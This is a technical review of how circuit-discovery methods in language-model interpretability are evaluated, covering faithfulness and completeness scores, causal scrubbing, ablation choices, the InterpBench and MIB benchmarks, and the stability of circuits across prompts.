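The first row gives perfect faithfulness. The second reveals that something is missing, because the model still answers correctly without P and the circuit doesn't. Wang and colleagues call this gap the incompleteness score:

incompleteness = |m(C without K) − m(G without K)|

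Here K is any set of components in the circuit, and the other symbols mean the same as in the faithfulness formula. In a complete circuit, the score is small for every K.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how components combine in terms of logic gates. If components P and Q feed an OR gate, either one alone has the full effect, so adding the other to the circuit can't improve its faithfulness. If the model needed both inputs, or added their contributions together, a circuit missing one would be less faithful, and an ordinary faithfulness test could detect the omission. Completeness tests are therefore most useful for finding backup components.

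Testing every K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and the classes produced only small gaps. The third method found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

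"Interpretability in the Wild" compared its main circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the main circuit, so by faithfulness alone the simpler circuit was better. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads hurt the simpler circuit much more than the full model, which has backup heads to take over.

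Backups also complicate the test for minimality. If a circuit contains both P and its backup Q, removing one head from P changes nothing unless Q has been removed too. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a component as necessary if removing it made a difference after they had removed some other set of components. Every head in their circuit passed, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value. The criterion is lenient because a researcher can try many sets and needs only one whose removal makes the head matter.

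Finally, they used the circuit to predict a mistake. Some of its heads detect the repeated name, so repeating the correct name too should cause errors. They took prompts in which John gives something to Mary and added a sentence in the middle that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. This supports their account of what the heads do, though they acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

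### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test proposed circuits more systematically. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component registers only whether a number is even. If so, the model should perform equally well when the component's output for 4 is replaced with its output for 18. If performance falls, the component was passing on information that the hypothesis left out.

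They applied the method to the two-step induction circuit in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The text came from OpenWebText, and they measured the loss only after tokens for which a simple copying rule usually predicts better than knowledge of common token pairs. They chose these tokens in advance, without checking whether copying would give the right answer in each passage. The test had four steps:

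1. They measured the model's normal loss, 0.160. They then gave its two induction heads a different, random passage while the rest of the model read the original, which raised the loss to 0.213. The heads' contribution was therefore worth 0.053.
2. They divided the textbook account into three claims about what an induction head reads. Its queries come straight from the current token's starting vector. Its keys come only from the previous-token head. Its values, the vectors it copies, come straight from the starting vectors of the tokens it attends to.
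3. They fed the random passage into every path that these claims treat as irrelevant, and measured the loss again.
4. They calculated the share of the 0.053 that survived: (0.213 − new loss) / 0.053.

The table gives this share as a percentage for the simple hypothesis and four refinements, each building on the one above it. The first three numeric columns show the results of testing each claim separately, and the last shows the results of testing all three together.

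| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Corrects for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

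At 35 percent, the loss is about 0.194, which is closer to the loss of a model whose induction heads read the wrong passage than to the normal 0.160. The textbook account identifies important paths but wrongly treats the others as irrelevant.

The refinements add two effects that the original hypothesis missed. First, several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and change its vector in a predictable way before the induction heads read it. Second, the induction heads also respond to matches longer than one token. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at a second "urs" two consecutive tokens match the earlier name. Scherlis likewise found that two-token matches account for part of an induction head's contribution.

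The correction in the fourth row concerns both the test and the model. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, such as each "Democratic" in a political article. All the copies start with the same vector, so attending to them has almost the same result as attending to the current token alone. But the scrubbing had replaced these attention patterns with ones from an unrelated passage, where the copies were in different positions. The earlier hypotheses had therefore scored lower because of a detail that hardly affects the head's output.

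The last refinement deals with positions where the previous-token head doesn't simply attend to the previous token, such as after "a" or "an", at a full stop, or next to curly quotation marks. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention patterns only within each group, much like exchanging one even number for another.

A higher percentage doesn't always mean a better explanation. When the researchers left the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies untouched, they recovered 91 percent, more than with any hypothesis in the table. They still preferred the more specific hypotheses, because an explanation that allows every path to matter would recover 100 percent and explain nothing. The percentages also apply only to the selected tokens, and the researchers report lower percentages over all tokens.

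### Statistical tests on published circuits

None of these tests sets a threshold for passing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. They allowed the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.
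- Independence: after they remove the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score. Any relation would mean that the remainder still holds information about the task.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing most irrelevant edges does. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

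The tests covered two circuits in tiny transformers built to run known programs, and four that researchers had found in trained models. The program circuits met all three criteria, as they should. The table shows the results for the other four. A circuit fails the independence test if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Circuit | Model | Prompts on which the circuit did better | Independence, p-value | Edges that could go without loss |
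|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Two layers, attention only | 3% | 0.669 | None found |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 24% | 0.01 | About 20% |
| Later year ("from 1517 to 15") | GPT-2 small | 7% | Below 0.001 | About 50% |
| Python documentation | Four layers, attention only | 10% | 0.01 | Conflicting results in the paper |

The induction circuit, which Conmy and colleagues had found using web text, passed the independence and minimality tests, and Shi and colleagues judged it the closest of the four to an ideal circuit. It also had the worst result on equivalence. That result counts against the circuit less than it seems to, because the test measures how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 1 percent lower than the model on every prompt would fail, but a circuit could pass by scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

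There are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking. The induction circuit comes from the smallest of the language models. Shi and colleagues tested it with zero ablation, following Conmy and colleagues, but used corrupted prompts for the other three. They found no evidence of a relation for induction (p = 0.669), but they didn't study how often the test misses a real one, and a weak relation would be hard to detect with only 40 passages in the induction set. The strength of the relation they measured was 0.001 for induction, IOI and Python documentation, although such values may not be strictly comparable across tasks.

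The apparent conflict between the minimality result for IOI and Wang and colleagues' finding that every head is necessary may come from differences in method. Wang and colleagues removed heads, while Shi and colleagues removed one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. Every edge in chain P would then look unnecessary as long as Q was there, and so would every edge in Q as long as P was there. Some of the 20 percent may therefore belong to backups rather than idle parts.

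A more basic test, comparing the published circuits with random ones, showed that they are clearly not arbitrary selections. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of GPT-2 small, and the induction circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent of its model.

Shi and colleagues concluded that a large drop in performance after removing a circuit can't establish the circuit's quality on its own. For IOI and the later-year task, removing the circuit alone did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened only when the removed values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, not with zeros.

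### How the score changes with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components or single edges
- what replacement values to use
- which token positions to include
- whether to remove clean values or restore them
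- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then measured the same IOI circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, followed the circuit's specified token positions, and got 87 percent. The table shows how other choices changed the result.

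| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Rises, to a median well over 100% |
| Use values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages | Falls |
| Treat all token positions alike | Falls |
| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Rises |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises |

The edge result is the most troubling because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and ablating edges at those positions tests that claim most directly. A median above 100 percent may mean that their circuit omits connections that suppress the answer.

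The order of averaging can affect a circuit's score as much as the choice of ablation. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. The second method gives a large weight to prompts on which the model has only a slight preference.

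Miller and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in factual recall. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. A typical prompt ends "Phil Simms plays the sport of", and its corrupted version names Babe Ruth, who played baseball. The circuit got no answers right when Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with values from corrupted prompts, but it did much better when they used averages instead.

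The fully ablated model's scores help explain the difference. When ablated with averages, it was right about 33 percent of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When ablated with values from corrupted prompts, it was never right, because those values carry evidence for a different sport. A circuit tested with those values has to outweigh that evidence as well as supply the correct answer. Miller and colleagues don't regard the result as a refutation, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to locate the recall step, not find a full circuit.

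The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. One of the tiny transformers built from a program outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge seems essential. Replacing the edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt of the same length changes nothing, because the position information is identical, so the edge seems unnecessary.

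Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is one reason ACDC did poorly on these models when it ablated with corrupted values. Miller and colleagues found that when they used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered it perfectly. They concluded that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until researchers also specify the ablation. For IOI, ablating with zeros suits researchers who want to include the components that establish that a name should come next, while ablating with averages over similar sentences suits those who take that for granted and want to know how the model chooses the name.

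### Scores on single questions

Even with a fixed ablation, the normalised score can be erratic outside carefully matched datasets. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. As they added edges to a circuit, its score fluctuated and often went above 1 or below 0.

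Their alternative, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), measures how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(empty)|, 1)

The "empty" value comes from running the model on the corrupted prompt. NDF lies between 0 and 1, and it penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. The table shows three marketing questions. The metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The last two columns use unrounded values.

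| Question | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

NDF is easier to average than the usual score, f, because one extreme question can no longer dominate the mean. But it adds no information, because it is computed from f alone, as 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). An f of 1.32, for example, always becomes 0.68. NDF also keeps the same denominator as f, which can still be very small. The circuit for question A misses the model's value by 0.14 and the one for question C by 1.09, yet both have an NDF of 0.

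In Question B, the corrupted prompt was supposed to remove what the model needs, but the model favoured the correct answer more strongly on it than on the original. An NDF of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit recovers 68 percent of an ability. A better formula can't fix this, so researchers need to check that the corrupted prompt removes the behaviour before they calculate any score.

Wu and Barez provide some evidence that NDF tracks something useful. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small was strongly biased towards "he" or "she" and made ten candidate circuits for each prompt. Disabling gender-related features in the circuit with the highest NDF reduced the bias by an average of 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the circuit with the lowest. The original bias was 0.542, so even the larger reduction was modest.

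Their main result warrants more caution. On MMLU, circuits with 1.3 percent of the model's edges reached an average NDF of about 0.6, but this average includes only the best of ten circuits for each question. They built the ten from the original wording and nine paraphrases, then used NDF on that same question both to select the best circuit and to evaluate it.

### Circuits that ignore token positions

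Most automatic searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt, although a head may do different things at different tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting errors. First, effects at different tokens can cancel. If an edge has an effect of +5 at one token and −4 at another, its total is 1, and a search may discard it. Second, the total can overestimate an edge's importance. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten tokens has a total of 10 and ranks above an edge with an effect of 6 at the one token that matters.

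To measure these errors, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts in different ways and compared the top 1 percent. Preventing positive and negative effects from cancelling changed 17.1 percent of these edges, and ranking edges by their largest effect at any token instead of their total changed 17.5 percent. Repeating the same ranking on different prompts changed less than 4 percent, so chance can't explain the differences.

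The position-aware method scores every edge separately at each position, including the connections through which a head reads from earlier tokens. On the later-year task, it found circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges than those from a position-blind search, and they were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from the design, since a position-blind circuit that needs an edge at one token must include it at all of them.

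Scoring by position is simple when every prompt has the same layout. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had a language model write the labels, which worked about as well as human labels when the language model was also shown which tokens most influenced the model under study. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt.

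They didn't test induction or factual recall, but the problem applies to both. Causal tracing on CounterFact gives the subject's last token a special role, which a position-blind circuit can't represent. Since subjects vary in length, researchers would need to give this token its own span. Repeated random tokens need no labels, because corresponding tokens are always in the same place. Web text is harder to label because the repeated pair can be anywhere in the passage, and a passage with several repeats may not fit a single order of spans.

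### What to report with a faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly and match the test to the claim. If they define a circuit by its edges, they should ablate edges, and if they define it at particular positions, they should test it at those positions. To make a score comparable with one from another study, a paper needs to give at least:

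- the model, the rule for selecting prompts, and whether the test prompts are different from those used in the search
- the source of the replacement values and, for averages, the number of prompts behind them
- the parts ablated (heads or edges) and the token positions
- the metric and the formula, including whether the averaging comes before or after the division
- the average metric for the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model
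- the size of the circuit and the score of random circuits of the same size
- the spread of scores across prompts
- the largest incompleteness score found, and how the researchers searched for it

The three averages in the fifth item take up one line and let a reader calculate either the simple percentage that Wang and colleagues used or the normalised score. The reader can also use them to check whether the ablation removed the behaviour.

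## Planted circuits and public leaderboards

A faithfulness score measures how well a single circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. To decide which search method to trust, researchers run several methods on the same models and prompts and rank the results. They either compare each circuit with a reference answer or measure its faithfulness.

### Scoring edges against a hand-found circuit

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods against published circuits. They measured each method's true-positive rate, which is the share of the published circuit's edges that the method keeps, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of all other edges that it keeps. A looser threshold usually raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

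Suppose a model has six edges, three of them in the reference circuit, and a search ranks all six in this order: in, in, out, in, out, out.

| Edges kept | In the reference | Outside it | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

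The area under this curve is 8/9, or about 0.89. That is also the chance that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

Now suppose the model does use the third edge and the people who found the circuit missed it. The same ranking would score a perfect 1 against a corrected reference. Its lower score would have come only from the original reference leaving out an edge that the model uses.

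ACDC had the largest area under the ROC curve on three of the five tasks with a published circuit, including IOI. With logit difference as its metric, it never found the IOI heads that lower the correct answer's logit. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The five tasks did not include induction because no complete circuit for it had been published.

A small false-positive rate can also hide many errors. The IOI reference contains 1,041 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A search with a false-positive rate of 3 percent would keep about 930 edges from outside the reference, almost as many as are in it.

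Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI reference on 10,000 prompts by replacing one component's output at a time with its output on another prompt. Replacing a component in the circuit changed the model's answer 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for a component outside it, but some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, where replacement changed the answer 99.9 percent of the time. The reference omits this layer because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads.

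### Building a model around a known circuit

One way to get a reliable reference is to write the algorithm first. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, compiles short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two transformers compiled with Tracr.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations and use only a small part of their capacity. A search method could do well on them by exploiting this simplicity.

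Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to carry out the same computations. They assigned each attention head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP layer to the corresponding MLP layer. The new models had up to four heads per layer, which left some heads with no assigned role. They called the training method strict interchange intervention training. It repeats three steps on pairs of inputs:

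1. Choose a component of the compiled model and replace its value on the first input with its value on the second. Do the same to the assigned component of the new model, and penalise the new model if the two outputs differ.
2. Choose a component of the new model with no assigned role and replace its value in the same way. Penalise the model if its output is no longer the correct answer for the first input.
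3. Run the new model on the first input without any replacement, and penalise wrong answers.

The second step makes the method strict. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the new model has three components, one of them assigned this calculation. The other two might add x and subtract x. They would cancel out whenever the researcher tested the assigned component, so the first and third steps would not detect the problem. But changing either one alone would change the output. When Gupta and colleagues left out the second step, they found components outside the intended circuit that affected the output.

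The resulting benchmark has 86 models. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, 59 came from the existing TracrBench collection, and the last model implements a simplified IOI circuit. The main evaluation used 16 of the program-based models, with tasks such as removing repeated tokens or reversing each word.

### How realistic the planted models are

For one program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of a compiled model, a model with the planted circuit, and an ordinary model trained only to give correct answers. The KL divergence between the ordinary and planted models was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled models. Across five programs, they also ran ACDC at different thresholds and recorded how accuracy changed as it removed components. The results for the ordinary models correlated at 0.80 with those for the planted models and at 0.57 with those for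 the compiled models.

In other respects, the planted models are unusual. They are very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues also found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors on the validation data. Methods such as EAP rely on gradients, so they may look worse on a planted model than on an ordinary one.

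The planted circuit also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the output of a single component outside the circuit with its value on another input almost never changed the answer, but replacing it with zero sometimes did. In a model that tracks the balance of opening and closing tokens, setting a component's output to zero changed the answer at least 75 percent of the time for half the components outside the circuit.

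Replacing all the components outside the circuit at once was also disruptive. With average values as replacements, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent, so a correct circuit can score badly on a faithfulness test. The training method had changed these components only one at a time, which did not prevent them from acting as backups for one another. To discourage such backups, Gupta and colleagues trained 69 later models by replacing a random subset of these components together at each step, half of them on average.

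Planting a circuit doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more TracrBench programs to the benchmark. In 21 cases, the trained model failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. The other eight were added. Planted models therefore tend to implement programs that this kind of training can reproduce, and those programs may not be typical of the algorithms in language models.

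### The ranking on planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to keep. One version learns a mask over whole components and the other learns a mask over edges. For each of the other methods, the table gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC result has a larger area under the ROC curve than a randomly drawn result from that method.

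| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |

They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models may miss a real difference. ACDC's advantage over the edge version of Subnetwork Probing is statistically significant but even smaller, so the result doesn't clearly separate the top three methods.

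Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to succeed on large ones. That argument is weaker for EAP, whose low score may come from the unusually small gradients.

### MIB

The second way to rank methods is to score how well their circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, which doesn't require a reference circuit. Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* to do this. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on tasks it can do reasonably well, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

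| Task | Corrupted prompt | Models | Training prompts | Prompts in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | A third name replaces the repeated one | All four | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition | Different numbers | Llama | 34,400 | 4,920 |
| Subtraction | Different numbers | Llama | 17,400 | 2,484 |
| Questions about colours | Different option labels or order | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 |
| Easy science questions | Different option labels or order | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 |
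| Hard science questions | Different option labels or order | Llama | 1,119 | 586 |

Addition and subtraction count as one combination. The prompt for each colour question includes the answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The model must give the letter of the right option. The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school exam questions.

Each clean prompt has fixed corrupted partners, so no method can benefit from an easier comparison. Every task has a public and a private test set. The private IOI prompts use sentence templates, names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Researchers upload either nine circuits of different sizes or a score for every edge, and the leaderboard tests them on the private prompts.

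A method can find a good circuit at one size and a poor one at another, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, f, at ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's edges. They then calculate two areas:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. A higher value is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at f = 1. Zero is best.

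The invented example below uses four sizes, including an empty circuit.

| Method | f at 0% | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Method A's circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and method B's favour it less strongly. Both differ from the model's behaviour by the same amount, so their CMD scores are equal, but A scores higher on CPR. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help produce the correct answer, and CMD to explaining the model's whole behaviour on the task.

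Both areas give little weight to small circuits, because circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges cover only 1 percent of the horizontal axis. If f stays between 0 and 1 there, even complete failure adds at most 0.01 to CMD. In GPT-2 small, 1 percent is about 325 edges, far more than the 68 that ACDC selected for the later-year task. A nearly perfect CMD is therefore weak evidence that circuits small enough for a person to interpret are faithful.

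### The main results

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best overall. They tested the original version (EAP-IG-inputs) and a slower one (EAP-IG-activations) that blends the internal values at each layer instead of the input vectors.

The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the 11 combinations, calculated from the published scores on the public test sets. The last column is the area under the ROC curve on a fifth model, which has a planted IOI circuit.

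| Method | CMD | CPR | ROC area, planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| EAP with averages as replacements | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons instead of edges | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Plain EAP does almost as well as EAP-IG on CMD, which supports the suspicion that its poor result on Gupta and colleagues' planted circuits was due to those models' small gradients. But it does much worse than EAP-IG on CPR. The CPR averages depend heavily on a few very high scores, such as 3.70 for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in Gemma. A score that high means the circuits typically favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did, not that they recovered more of the model's algorithm.

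Methods that searched with values from corrupted prompts did better than those that used average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation also uses corrupted prompts. But on the planted circuit, EAP did slightly better with averages.

The two kinds of ranking disagree in other ways. Information flow routes, which compares one component's output with the next one's input and makes no interventions, matched EAP-IG-inputs on the planted circuit but did far worse on behaviour. Exact patching of every edge, which EAP approximates, had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but scored 0.28 on the planted circuit, below random. It also did poorly on IOI in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.49.

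Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. The planted result comes from only one small model, so it can't show which ranking is better. But a method that reproduces behaviour well may not have found the right edges.

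The public and private scores were mostly close. For GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-inputs had a CMD of 0.03 on the public IOI prompts and 0.02 on the private ones, so its circuits generalized beyond the names and sentence templates used to find them.

### The other track

*MIB*'s second track tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept, such as the country a city is in. A method selects part of an internal vector, often after transforming the vector. The evaluation replaces that part, as in RAVEL, and counts how often the model gives the expected output.

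Only this track includes RAVEL, using its prompts about cities. The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the vector from examples of the concept. In Gemma, it averaged 75 percent accuracy across layers for a city's continent, 57 percent for its country and 63 percent for its language. Replacing the whole vector gave 48, 49 and 46 percent, because it changes all three attributes together. These results suggest that a model stores the attributes partly separately, but they don't identify the heads and MLP layers that retrieve one of them to complete a sentence.

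### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used *MIB* for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams in the circuit track and one in the other.

Mondorf and colleagues combined methods. One version averaged the edge scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which edges to prune. Their strongest entry, a hybrid, averaged the scores from all four methods.

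Nikankin and colleagues scored edges with EAP-IG but changed how they selected them. They recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training prompts and discarded edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that helped, and used an optimisation procedure to choose the edges together instead of one by one. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output.

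For each combination, the table compares the best entry with the best baseline that Arad and colleagues list. All scores come from the private test sets.

| Model and task | CMD, baseline | CMD, entry | CPR, baseline | CPR, entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
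| Llama, arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Qwen, colours | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Gemma, colours | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama, colours | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Gemma, easy science | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable but name no overall winner. The hybrid had the best CPR on the three combinations Mondorf and colleagues entered, and Nikankin and colleagues had some of the best CMD scores. Several baselines already had CMD scores close to zero, which left little room for improvement. The list also omits exact edge patching, which reached 0.01 on GPT-2 small in the earlier private test by Mueller and colleagues.

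Some gains are smaller than the difference between two published scores for the same baseline. For EAP-IG-inputs on the colour questions in Qwen, Mueller and colleagues report a private CMD of 0.13, while Arad and colleagues report 0.08. Its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small is 2.07 in the first report and 1.85 in the second. The IOI difference may partly come from test set size, which Arad and colleagues list as 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000, but the colour test has 50 questions in both reports. Neither report gives a margin of error for these scores, so a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that one method is better.

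The gains in the other track were clearer. Hirlimann and colleagues added nonlinear functions to the training of distributed alignment search. In Llama, this raised average accuracy on RAVEL from 58 to 70 percent for countries and from 63 to 72 percent for languages. Arad and colleagues warn that a method that is flexible enough can construct a concept the model doesn't use, so higher accuracy needs further checks.

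### What the rankings mean for induction and recall

*MIB*'s circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It has no induction task and no recall task like those built from CounterFact. None of the 16 programs in the main *InterpBench* evaluation implements induction or factual recall.

The included IOI and science-question tasks are not good substitutes for induction and factual-recall datasets. IOI involves induction heads in GPT-2 small, but they don't copy the answer. The science questions require knowledge from training, but their corrupted prompts ask the same question with different labels or a different order of options, so the model needs the same fact for both prompts. Comparing the two therefore cancels much of the recall and picks out the components that connect the answer to its label.

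EAP-IG's *MIB* ranking alone is therefore not enough to justify using it to find an induction or recall circuit. Exact edge patching was the best method on one task in GPT-2 small but did poorly on the same task in Qwen, and rankings could shift at least as much on a new task. The more direct evidence is narrow. Conmy and colleagues compared methods on induction in a two-layer model, where ACDC did slightly better, and Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did better than EAP on capitals and countries.

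Adding induction to these benchmarks looks feasible. Repeated random tokens are easy to generate and to pair with corrupted prompts, and the two-step induction algorithm is short enough to write as a RASP program. A planted induction circuit would show whether a circuit search finds both the previous-token head and the induction head.

Factual recall is harder to plant because researchers disagree about the algorithm. They could build two models that store the same facts, one following the additive account and the other the selective account. If a search method couldn't distinguish them, its results on GPT-2 XL would be poor evidence for either account.

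## Whether new samples, wordings and variants give the same circuit

Researchers often write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit", as if each behaviour had exactly one. If so, searches for the same behaviour on different prompts should find roughly the same circuit. Several papers from 2026 test this by changing the prompts and comparing the resulting circuits.

### Three changes and two comparisons

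Researchers can change a dataset in three ways:

- A new sample keeps the templates but changes the words that fill them, such as the names in an IOI prompt.
- A new wording keeps the task but changes the template.
- A new variant changes the task slightly, for example by adding a third person to an IOI prompt.

Researchers can compare the circuits' edges or what the circuits do. Jaccard overlap compares edges by dividing the number that two circuits share by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. If one search finds edges a, b, c and d, and another finds b, c, d and e, the circuits share three of five edges, so their overlap is 0.6. That looks low when each circuit shares three quarters of its edges with the other. Overlap also falls when circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 40 edges contains every edge of a circuit of 20, the overlap is only 0.5. Larger circuits overlap more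 by chance. Two random selections of 5 percent of a model's edges would overlap by about 0.03, but two selections of 30 percent would overlap by about 0.18.

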